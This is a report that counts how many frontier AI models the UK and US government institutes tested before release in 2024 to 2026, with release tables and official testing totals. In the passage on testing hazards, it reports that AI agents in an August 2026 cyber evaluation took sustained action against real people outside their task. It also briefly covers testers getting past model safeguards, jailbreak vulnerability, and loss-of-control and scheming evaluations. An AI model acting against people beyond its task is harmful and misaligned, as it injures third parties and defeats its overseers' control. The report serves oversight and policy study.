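# How many frontier AI models governments tested before release, 2024 to 2026

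## What government pre-deployment testing is and how it can be counted

In government pre-deployment testing, a state institute starts testing a new AI model before customers outside the developer can use it. The models tested are frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available when they come out, such as the leading versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Two bodies do most of this testing. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research body inside the British government, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal standards agency. Both rely on developers to provide models voluntarily. Neither publishes the share of new models it tests, so that share has to be worked out by counting, and the result depends heavily on the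 counting rules.

### Origins

Government pre-deployment testing grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. On the summit's second day, leaders from ten countries and the European Union met executives from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. They backed testing the next generation of models before and after deployment. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the official record of the session, states this as a shared ambition and sets no deadline and no penalty for companies that don't take part.

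Britain launched its institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, at the summit and wanted a testing process ready for the models due in 2024. During the summit, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a counterpart inside NIST in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The British team was testing within months. Its chair wrote in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published that spring, that the team had already tested one frontier model before deployment, but he did not name it.

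On 29 August 2024 the American institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the first of their kind between the US government and AI companies. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that set up access to its "major new models" before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British partner. Jackson (2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. NIST's announcement did not define "major", which makes it hard to tell which releases the agreements were meant to cover. NIST has since renegotiated both agreements, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

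Both institutes changed their names in 2025. On 14 February the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the British institute's name. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected the institute's focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. On 3 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The new centre was to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

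At the end of September 2026, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Morales, 2026) reported that the president had told agencies to stop writing "artificial intelligence". By mid-October, CAISI had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably for that reason. Its remit on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is nearly word for word the 2025 one, with "SI" in place of "AI". Most of the evidence from these years uses the older name, CAISI. The British institute kept its name in 2026 but moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*.

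### What happens in a test

In February 2024 the British AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote that it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model. It therefore chose models by estimated risk, using rough indicators such as the amount of computation used in training and how widely the developer planned to make the model available.

The developer then gives the testers access to the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study for the defence think tank RUSI, notes that pre-deployment evaluations typically use development checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model saved while it is being developed. The released model may therefore differ from the one tested. Access also varies in depth. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send questions and read answers, while white-box access extends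 to the trained parameters and development records.

For government testers, safeguards matter as much as the depth of access. Safeguards are the refusal training and filters that stop a released model from helping with dangerous requests. They also make the model's capabilities harder to measure, because its refusal to answer questions about a pathogen reveals little about its knowledge of the subject. Testers who receive a model with its safeguards on have to get around them before they can measure those capabilities. Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and some of the testing can take place in classified settings.

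Testers in the two countries look for different things. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed loss of control among four priorities, alongside dangerous capabilities, harms to society and the strength of safeguards. Loss of control covers a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself to other machines or resist their intervention. CAISI's published remit does not mention loss of control by name. Two releases can therefore both have had a government test without being tested for the same dangers.

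The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* is the fullest public account of the testing itself. It describes a pilot scheme and predates the institute's 2025 renaming. The cheapest method is to ask the model a large set of questions, on biology for example, and have a second AI model mark the answers against a rubric written by experts. Testers also connect the model to software tools and set it multi-step tasks. In one common format, they hide a piece of text, the "flag", in a target computer system and record whether the model can break in and find it. In red teaming, specialists try to get harmful help out of the model. The slowest method is the human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task using the model with how well they do it using ordinary tools such as internet search.

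Doing all of this for every model would take too long, so the institute arranged the work in tiers. Automated tests come first and run within a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If they show signs of a relevant jump in a dangerous area, staff move to a second tier and spend another one to two weeks manually trying to draw out more of the model's abilities and devising new attacks on its safeguards. A large jump, or a worrying result at the second tier, leads to full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which can take several more weeks. Taking a model through all three tiers in turn could take a month or more. The institute called the scheme its "ideal end state" and did not know how often the quick tests would miss something the slower ones would catch.

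This kind of testing can itself be hazardous. During a cyber evaluation that UK AISI reported in August 2026, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, well outside their task. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

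After testing, the evaluators report their findings to the developer. If they have found wording that reliably gets past a model's refusals, the developer can try to fix this before launch. Officials also learn from the testing, and in the United States evaluators from several agencies may take part.

### Advice without a veto

Developers decide for themselves what to do with the findings. From the outset the British institute declined to certify any system as "safe", partly because its staff thought the methods too immature to support a certificate, and it took no responsibility for release decisions. In 2024 it described itself as a "secondary check" and said it was not a regulator. The position had not changed by October 2026, when the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) disclaimed any wish to impose requirements on developers. NIST's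 public accounts of the American agreements mention feedback and "voluntary product improvements", but no power for the testers to stop a launch. A June 2026 executive order made federal access more formal, though still within what was labelled a voluntary framework.

UK AISI also has no legal power to compel access to models and depends on the goodwill of the companies, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). In autumn 2026, a request from the White House was enough to interrupt that access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked the two companies to keep their newest models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. Washington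 then dropped the request, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

### Counting tests against releases

The natural measure of how much governments test is coverage, the share of releases that had a government pre-deployment test. Neither the number of tested releases nor the total number of releases can simply be looked up.

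The denominator needs a rule for what counts as a release. Developers release small, cheap and specialised versions alongside their main models, and counting them all would make coverage look low even if the institutes had tested every important model. A narrower unit is the flagship release, a new or newly numbered general-purpose model that its developer presents at launch as its most capable. Models announced together count once. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, for example, count as one release if OpenAI presented either as its most capable model at the time, and otherwise they do not count. Launch is the first day that customers outside the developer can use the model, even if access is limited to a selected few.

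The rule relies on the developer's own description, without independent verification, and it leaves out lesser models that might still be dangerous. But an outsider can apply it using public announcements, which would not be possible with a rule based on, say, the computation used in training.

For the numerator, each release gets one of three labels. It is *confirmed tested* if the developer, an institute or a government has said it was tested before launch, *reported untested* if the press has said it was not, and *not stated* otherwise. A test by one government is enough for a release to count as covered, which matters for the models of 22 September 2026. Press reports citing unnamed sources suggest that Britain did not test them before launch, and neither company had replied to Kelly by publication. The reports do not establish whether American officials had tested the models before launch,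 and the request was reportedly meant to let the Americans test first.

A model marked "not stated" may still have been tested by a government. The British institute keeps its methods confidential and has said since 2024 that it publishes only some of its results, withholding what is commercially or nationally sensitive. Developers choose what goes into a system card, the document that describes a new model's capabilities, risks and safety tests, and may leave out a government test. The British government announced its first pre-deployment test without naming the model, so unless the developer has since disclosed the test, one release from around the beginning of 2024 is listed as "not stated" although a government tested it.

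Assuming that every unstated case was tested would also be an error, because an institute that cannot test everything must have skipped some models without saying so. Coverage is therefore best reported as a range. If *N* is the number of flagship releases, *C* the number confirmed tested and *S* the number not stated, coverage is at least *C*/*N*, which assumes that every unstated case went untested, and at most (*C* + *S*)/*N*, which assumes that all of them were tested. In an invented example of 20 releases, with 12 confirmed tested, 2 reported untested and 6 not stated, coverage lies between 60% and 90%. Reporting only the 60% figure would treat the lack of a record for those 6 releases as evidence that they went untested.

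Official totals cannot replace this count because they include tests that do not belong in the fraction. The fraction excludes tests that began after launch, such as the British institute's April 2024 exercise on models already open to the public. It also excludes tests of models that never reach customers, since there is no release to match them to. NIST noted in May 2026 that CAISI had evaluated some models that remained unreleased. Coverage also does not measure effort, so a release is counted the same way whether it received a few days of automated questions or two months of red teaming.

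The count also excludes tests by private organisations, several of which evaluate frontier models before launch by arrangement with the developers. METR, a nonprofit, measures how far a model can carry out substantial tasks on its own, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Their work may be as thorough as an institute's, or more so, but it does not show what governments examined. The British founding paper also argued that only governments can test for national security risks, because the tests draw on secret knowledge. If a system card mentions "external testers" without naming a government body, the release is therefore recorded as "not stated". Institutes sometimes bring in outside help, as UK AISI did when it worked with the security firm Trail of Bits on early cyber research. A pre-launch test counts if a government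 institute leads it, regardless of who supplies the specialists.

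## How many frontier models were released, and how often

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI made 49 flagship releases between January 2024 and 5 December 2026: 10 in 2024, 17 in 2025 and 22 in 2026. Four leading Chinese developers made at least 28 more. These totals depend on debatable decisions about what to include, and other reasonable ways of counting give from about half a dozen models a year to nearly two hundred.

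### Flagship releases

The flagship rule needs three additions. An update sold under the same name does not count. A preview and its finished model count as one release, dated from the preview. Slower, costlier settings and reasoning versions of an existing model, such as OpenAI's o3-pro or Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, do not count separately.

The research group Epoch AI publishes a dated list of models, running to 13 August 2026, with each model's score on an index that combines many capability tests. Some of its dates are later than the first customer access. For example, it gives April 2025 for xAI's Grok 3, but paying subscribers to the social network X had the model in February. The table therefore uses the earliest known date of customer access.

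| Developer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 (4 Mar), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 Jun) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Mythos Preview (7 Apr), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (9 Jun), Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 Sep), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 Nov) |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (13 May), o1-preview (12 Sep) | GPT-4.5 (27 Feb), o3 (16 Apr), GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5.1 (12 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), GPT-5.5 (23 Apr), GPT-5.6 (9 Jul), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep), GPT-6.2 Astra (17 Nov) |
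| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (8 Feb), Gemini 1.5 Pro (15 Feb) | Gemini 2.0 Pro (5 Feb), Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 Mar), Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb), Gemini 4 Argon (30 Sep), Gemini 4 Carbon (28 Oct) |
| Meta | Llama 3 (18 Apr), Llama 3.1 (23 Jul) | Llama 4 (5 Apr) | Muse Spark (8 Apr), Muse Spark 1.1 (9 Jul), Muse Spark 1.2 (5 Aug), Muse Wonder (12 Oct) |
| xAI (now SpaceX Super Intelligence) | Grok-1.5 (15 May), Grok-2 (20 Aug) | Grok 3 (17 Feb), Grok 4 (9 Jul), Grok 4.1 (17 Nov) | Grok 4.20 (17 Feb), Grok 4.3 (17 Apr), Grok 4.5 (8 Jul), Grok 4.6 (12 Aug), Grok 4.7 (21 Sep) |
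| DeepSeek | V2 (7 May), V3 (26 Dec) | R1 (20 Jan), V3.1 (21 Aug), V3.2 (29 Sep) | V4 (24 Apr) |
| Alibaba | Qwen2 (7 Jun), Qwen2.5 (19 Sep) | Qwen2.5-Max (25 Jan), Qwen3 (28 Apr), Qwen3-Max (24 Sep) | Qwen3.5 (16 Feb), Qwen3.6-Max (20 Apr), Qwen3.7-Max (19 May), Qwen3.8-Max (19 Jul) |
| Moonshot AI | no dated entry | Kimi K2 (12 Jul) | Kimi K2.5 (27 Jan), Kimi K2.6 (20 Apr), Kimi K3 (16 Jul), Kimi K3.1 Pro (23 Oct) |
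| Z.ai | no dated entry | GLM-4.5 (29 Jul), GLM-4.6 (30 Sep), GLM-4.7 (22 Dec) | GLM-5 (11 Feb), GLM-5.1 (7 Apr), GLM-5.2 (16 Jun), GLM-5.3 (14 Aug), GLM-5.4 (23 Nov) |

The table includes two models that scored below earlier models from the same developer, because each was launched as the new top of a line. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out, but it scored well below the company's earlier reasoning model, o1, on Epoch AI's index. Grok 4.3 scored about three points below Grok 4.20. The release date of GPT-5.6 is uncertain. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had at first limited the release at the US government's request. If selected customers had the model in June, its release belongs in the first half of 2026 instead of the second.

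The most important exclusions are Anthropic's later Opus models. Opus was the company's top tier until April 2026, when Mythos Preview, available only to selected organisations, replaced it. Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 all came out after that, when some customers already had a stronger Anthropic model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna ranked below GPT-6 Astra, which had come out less than three weeks earlier. None of the models in the September 2026 dispute over British access therefore counts as a flagship.

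Google's frontier releases are harder to count. It released no new Pro model between February and the end of September 2026, but it released four models in its cheaper Flash line, numbered 3.5 to 3.8. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 157.1 on Epoch AI's index, against 154.6 for the Pro model above it in Google's lineup. Leaving out the Flash models makes Google look less active than it was.

A looser rule would add 11 releases, raising the five American developers' total for 2026 from 22 to 33. The additions would be the four Opus models, the four Flash models, and three OpenAI releases (GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI sold for programming; the GPT-6 Sol and Luna pair; and GPT-6.1).

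| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI | Five American developers | Four Chinese developers | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Jun 2024 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
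| Jul–5 Dec 2026 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 13 | 5 | 18 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 49 | 28 | 77 |

The dip in late 2024 is partly due to the counting rule, which leaves out three American releases. In those months, Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the old name, OpenAI replaced o1-preview with the finished o1, and Google launched an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash. Counting them would double the American total for the half-year, from three to six.

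The Chinese totals are minimums, particularly before mid-2025, because Epoch AI's dated list is patchy for that period and omits models such as Z.ai's GLM-4. The Chinese models are in a separate column because most were some months behind the leaders. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026, about five points below Anthropic's Fable 5. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so the gap is four to five months of progress. Some American flagships were further behind. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, released three weeks after Kimi K3, scored 155.2.

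### How often they came

The next table gives the median number of days between a developer's consecutive flagship releases. Each gap counts toward the year of the later release, and the earliest gaps start from a model released in 2023.

| Developer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 106 | 75 | 69 |
| OpenAI | 156 | 97 | 75 |
| Google | 32 | 238 | 93 |
| Meta | 186 | 256 | 80 |
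| xAI | 146 | 142 | 59 |
| All gaps at the five | 106 | 113 | 71 |

Some of these medians are based on very few releases. Google's 2024 figure comes from two models launched a week apart, and Meta's 2025 figure comes from a single gap. The medians in the bottom row are more reliable because they are based on 10 gaps in 2024, 17 in 2025 and 22 in 2026. They changed little between 2024 and 2025, then fell from about 16 weeks to about 10 in 2026. All five developers had a shorter median gap in 2026 than in 2025. The 2026 median for the four Chinese developers was about 11 weeks.

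An institute that wanted to test every American flagship model would have to keep up with all five developers. Together they released one every 37 days on average in 2024, every 21 days in 2025 and every 15 days in 2026.

The releases also come in clusters. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all launched between 12 and 24 November 2025, and Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 and Muse Spark 1.1 launched on 8 and 9 July 2026. If testing one model through every tier takes a month or more, as the British institute estimated for its pilot scheme, testers would have to work on several models in parallel at such times.

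### Record-setting models

Companies can release models more often without setting new records more often. In Epoch AI's list, six models set a new high score at release in 2024, seven in 2025, and four between January and 13 August 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5. All 17 came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The list omits Mythos Preview, which might have held the record for a time, and counts costlier settings, such as GPT-5.4 Pro, as separate models.

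This count has grown much more slowly than the flagship count. Much of the growth in flagships came from point releases and from developers catching up with the leaders. For an institute mainly concerned with abilities that no earlier model had, the testing workload has therefore risen less than the flagship count. But this count is hard to use for choosing which models to test, because nobody knows for certain that a model will set a record until someone has measured it.

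### Models above a compute threshold

Frontier models can be classified by training compute, which does not depend on marketing. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP as its threshold for general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risks". Through mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that threshold, and another 22 that were probably below it but could not be ruled out.

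Unlike the flagship count, the count of 33 includes three video generators (OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3) and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. It also includes models from before 2024, such as GPT-4, and models from developers outside the nine above, and it treats variants built on the same large model as one.

Compute was a reasonable stand-in for capability when developers improved their models mostly by making training runs bigger. It has since become a weaker one, in part because the leading companies stopped publishing the figures. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and none of those nine is for a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. It estimated many of the rest from the models' test scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model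 estimated at 2 × 10^25 could easily fall below the 10^25 threshold.

Reasoning models have further weakened the link between training compute and capability. They use extra computation on each answer, so a model can improve a great deal without a larger initial training run. This is why Epoch AI could not infer the training compute of o1 or o3 from their scores. DeepSeek-R1 is not among the 33 models, yet it scored about two points higher on the capability index than GPT-4.5, which is on the list with an estimated 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

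The number of models above a fixed compute threshold also grows every year. In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first notable model to pass 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected from past trends that about 10 models would pass 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with scenarios for the later date ranging from 10 to 80. These figures are projections from May 2025 and count separate training runs, so they cannot replace a record of what developers released. For instance, they count DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3.

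A relative threshold is one way to deal with the growing total. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines a frontier model as one that was in the top ten by training compute when it was released. This keeps small models out as the field grows, but it still depends on unpublished compute figures.

### Every model with a system card

The widest sensible denominator is every model or update for which a developer publishes a system card. This would add releases that are not new flagships. For example, none of the eight latest entries on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page in late 2026 describes a new flagship. They include documents for an image generator, a voice model, a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, a cyber version of GPT-6, and October updates to GPT-6 Sol and Luna, as well as an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card for GPT-6.1 Terra.

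A count of cards would depend on developers' publishing habits as well as on the number of models, because one card may cover three models and one model may have several addenda. Counting the models themselves is more consistent. Epoch AI's capability list has 32 entries from the five American developers between 1 January and 13 August 2026, including small models and more expensive settings. The same developers made 14 flagship releases in that time.

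Commercial catalogues list even more models. LLM Gateway's *When every LLM was released*, from a company that sells access to many developers' models through one interface, lists 49 models released in 2024, 186 in 2025 and 184 in 2026 up to 9 October. At that pace, 2026 would end at about 240. The catalogue includes image and video generators and reflects what the company chooses to offer. Its count nearly quadrupled from 2024 to 2025, which may be partly because it never listed some older models. The figures are best treated as a rough upper limit on the number of frontier models released.

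### The same tests over different totals

The share of frontier models that governments tested before release depends on which releases count as frontier. Suppose, using invented numbers, that governments tested 12 releases before launch in a given period. That would be 75% of 16 flagship releases, 40% of 30 models above a compute threshold, or 20% of 60 models and updates with published system cards.

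| Denominator in the illustration | Releases | Coverage with 12 tested | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship releases | 16 | 75% | How often did a government test a developer's best model before customers had it? |
| Models above a compute threshold | 30 | 40% | How many of the largest training runs did a government examine before release? |
| Models and updates with system cards | 60 | 20% | How much of what developers themselves assessed for safety did a government also test? |

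Dividing the 12 tested releases by the 16 flagship releases gives flagship coverage only if all 12 were flagships. If four of them were smaller models, coverage would be 8 out of 16, or 50%. This mistake is easy to make with official totals because they may combine flagships with smaller models.

The flagship count is the most useful of the three for judging whether testing kept up with the frontier, because it covers the models most likely to bring new dangers. The system-card count is better for finding gaps in testing below the flagships. Those gaps matter because a cheap model can match the previous year's flagship, and far more people may use it.

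### Point releases, staged releases and shared models

Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has changed. GPT-5.1 counts as a flagship because it has a new number, although it scored slightly below GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's October 2024 upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained more than four points but does not count, because the company kept the name. The wider totals have a similar problem. A count based on training compute would normally exclude both updates, since neither necessarily involved a new large training run, while a count based on system cards might include both.

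A model released in stages has more than one possible launch date, and we use the first. Google offered Gemini 4 Argon to selected customers through its Fairwind Program on 30 September 2026 and to everyone on 13 October. It released Gemini 4 Carbon the same way, to selected customers on 28 October and to everyone on 10 November. A government test of Argon that began on 5 October would therefore not count as pre-deployment. Dating from general availability would count that test, but it would leave out Mythos Preview, because Anthropic never opened it to the public.

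A model can also change between stages. DeepSeek released a preview of V4-Pro in April 2026 and the finished version in August. Epoch AI scored the preview at 149.2 and the finished version at 155.2, a larger gain than most newly numbered models showed over their predecessors. The flagship rule treats the two versions as one release, so a test of the preview would count for both, even though the preview was noticeably weaker.

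Anthropic's newest releases raise a different problem, because the company sells one model in two configurations. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Fable 5 went on general sale on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, for approved organisations, came out the same day. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reports that the two share an underlying model. In Fable 5, safeguards pass higher-risk requests, such as certain questions about cyber-attacks or biology, to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifted some of those restrictions in Mythos 5.

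Counting Mythos 5 and Fable 5 once makes sense for capability tests, since a test of Mythos 5 largely shows what Fable 5 can do. But their safeguards differ by design, so a safeguard result for one may not hold for the other, and counting them once makes less sense there. Counting each configuration separately would raise Anthropic's 2026 total from five to eight.

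## What governments say about how many models they test

British and American officials have published a few running totals for their testing, and British ministers have told Parliament which companies give their institute access. None of these statements gives the number of releases that either government tested before launch. The strongest statement, from July 2026, would mean that British testing covered about two-thirds of recent American flagship models, if it was exactly right.

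### The published totals

The British institute disclosed very little at first. In May 2024 it released results for five models, identified only by colour. According to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024), all five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that the institute declined to say whose models they were.

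The first total came that November in *Our First Year*, an anniversary post by the institute's director and chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung. They wrote that the institute had evaluated 16 models. Hersey (2024) reported the figure on 15 November in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. *Our First Year* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with the institute, but does not give the number of models from each.

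By 28 October 2025 the total was "over 30 models from leading AI companies", according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), a written answer to Parliament from the junior technology minister, Kanishka Narayan. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), by the institute's new director, repeated the figure in December under a heading about testing more systems than ever before, a description that fits any running total that has grown. Narayan gave MPs "over 30" again on 28 April 2026, in another written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026). The latest known British total, in the technology department's annual report of 14 July 2026 (DSIT, 2026), is still "more than 30". The report covers the year to 31 March, so the number may have been some months old when it came out.

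The only American total is for evaluations rather than models. On 5 May 2026, NIST announced that CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", some of them on unreleased models.

The table sets each total beside the number of flagship releases that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had made since January 2024.

| Date | Official total | Flagship releases by the five American developers since January 2024 |
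|---|---|---|
| 15 Nov 2024 | UK AISI: 16 models | 10 |
| 28 Oct 2025 | UK AISI: over 30 models | 22 |
| 28 Apr 2026 | UK AISI: over 30 models | 35 |
| 5 May 2026 | CAISI: more than 40 evaluations | 35 |
| 14 Jul 2026 | UK AISI: more than 30 models | 39 |

Dividing the British totals by the number of releases gives 160% for November 2024 and at least 141% for October 2025. If the total had stayed at 31, the result for July 2026 would be 79%. Coverage cannot exceed 100%, so the first two results cannot be coverage rates, and the apparent drop by 2026 is not meaningful either.

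### Why the division fails

The British total includes tests that began after launch. In an October 2025 answer, Narayan described evaluations "both pre and post deployment", and Ilott and Leung wrote that the institute regularly tested publicly available models to get a snapshot of the frontier. None of them said how many tests began before launch and how many after.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of two years of testing, draws on work with "more than 30 frontier systems" and focuses on models released between 2022 and October 2025. The institute opened in November 2023, so it can only have tested the 2022 models after their release. It also tests open-source models where they help it understand the wider field. The report combines results across developers and doesn't list the models, so an outsider can't subtract the older ones from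 the total.

Another problem with CAISI's figure is that it counts evaluations rather than models. If CAISI tested an early checkpoint of a model for cyber skills, tested the finished model for biology, and attacked its safeguards after launch, that could count as three evaluations of one release. NIST does not explain how it counts. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had announced agreements with the American institute before May 2026. They made 15 flagship releases between signing those agreements in August 2024 and NIST's announcement. CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations averages over two and a half per release, which suggests that CAISI either tested many smaller models or counted some models more than once.

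NIST's total of 40 may include more than tests done before release. The preceding sentence mentions evaluation before release as well as "post-deployment assessment and other research", and "such evaluations" could refer to all of these or only to the first. CAISI has also evaluated Chinese models that were already public, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it is unclear whether the 40 includes them. NIST did not name the models that were still unreleased in May, and some may have been released since.

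The two countries' totals can't safely be added, because both institutes may have counted the same models. Ilott and Leung mentioned "several joint testing exercises" with the American government.

Even a clean total of models tested would give only an upper limit on coverage, the share of releases that were tested. If an institute has tested *T* models and developers have made *N* releases, coverage is at most *T*/*N*, and it may be lower because some tested models may not be among those releases. The limit is uninformative when *T* is larger than *N*, as it was for American flagships until at least late 2025. It is more useful with the widest denominator, LLM Gateway's commercial catalogue, which lists 235 models from 2024 and 2025. If "more than 30" meant no more than 39 at the end of 2025, the number of models the British institute had tested, before or after launch, was at most 17% of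 the number in the catalogue.

### What the British rise shows

Between 15 November 2024 and 28 October 2025, the British total rose from 16 models to "over 30". That is at least 15 more in about eleven and a half months, or at least 1.3 a month. The first year's 16 models also work out at about 1.3 a month. If "over 30" meant as many as 39, the later rate was about two a month. The published figures are therefore consistent with anything from no acceleration to an increase of about half in the monthly rate.

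The five American developers released 12 flagship models in the same eleven and a half months. The institute added at least 15 models to its total, so it could have tested all 12, but some of the models it added may have been older, smaller or from other developers.

The published total is no use for measuring the pace of testing after October 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released nine flagship models between Narayan's two written answers. If the institute had tested all nine, its total in April 2026 would have been at least 40, or at least 37 if the October figure already included the three models that launched in November. "Over 30" would still have been true, but an odd way for a minister to describe a total near or above 40. Either officials were reusing an old figure or the institute had tested fewer new models than its access would suggest. The first seems more likely, because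 Narayan, Beaumont and the technology department all used nearly the same phrase between October 2025 and July 2026, but the totals alone are not enough to be sure.

### Which companies gave access

Statements about access are more useful than the totals because they concern particular companies and usually refer to testing before launch. The earliest came shortly before the July 2024 general election. In a report summarised in Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-deployment testing. The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused and to publish the reasons the developer gave.

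The committee treated a refusal as a breach of what companies had agreed at Bletchley Park, but the official record of the summit describes only a shared ambition. The finding shows that the institute's coverage was incomplete in its first months. Rowe's summary does not name the companies or give the number of models, so the size of the gap cannot be determined from it.

By January 2026 ministers were refusing to say which models were being tested, the opposite of what the committee wanted. They were asked in a parliamentary question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute their latest models before release, on the assumption that Google DeepMind had done so with Gemini 3. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", citing "commercial and security sensitivities". His refusal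 covered all four companies, so it is not evidence that any of them withheld a model. On that answer alone, their models remain "not stated".

The government soon broke this policy. On 16 June 2026 a minister told peers that the institute was "one of only a handful of organisations" to have had both Mythos and Fable before release, according to the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister did not specify whether "Mythos" meant April's Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, launched a week earlier. Either way, the statement confirms that the government tested the June release, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 count as one release.

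### Narayan's claim of full coverage

Narayan made a much broader claim to the Commons Business and Trade Committee on 8 July 2026 (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). The Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard said the institute had no legal authority to demand models and so was "not testing any of these models". Narayan replied that Britain was the only country outside the United States with pre-deployment access to the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Maynard asked whether that meant all the models or some. The minister said he did not know about the first generation, but that among recent models the institute had evaluated "all the core frontier models" from those companies.

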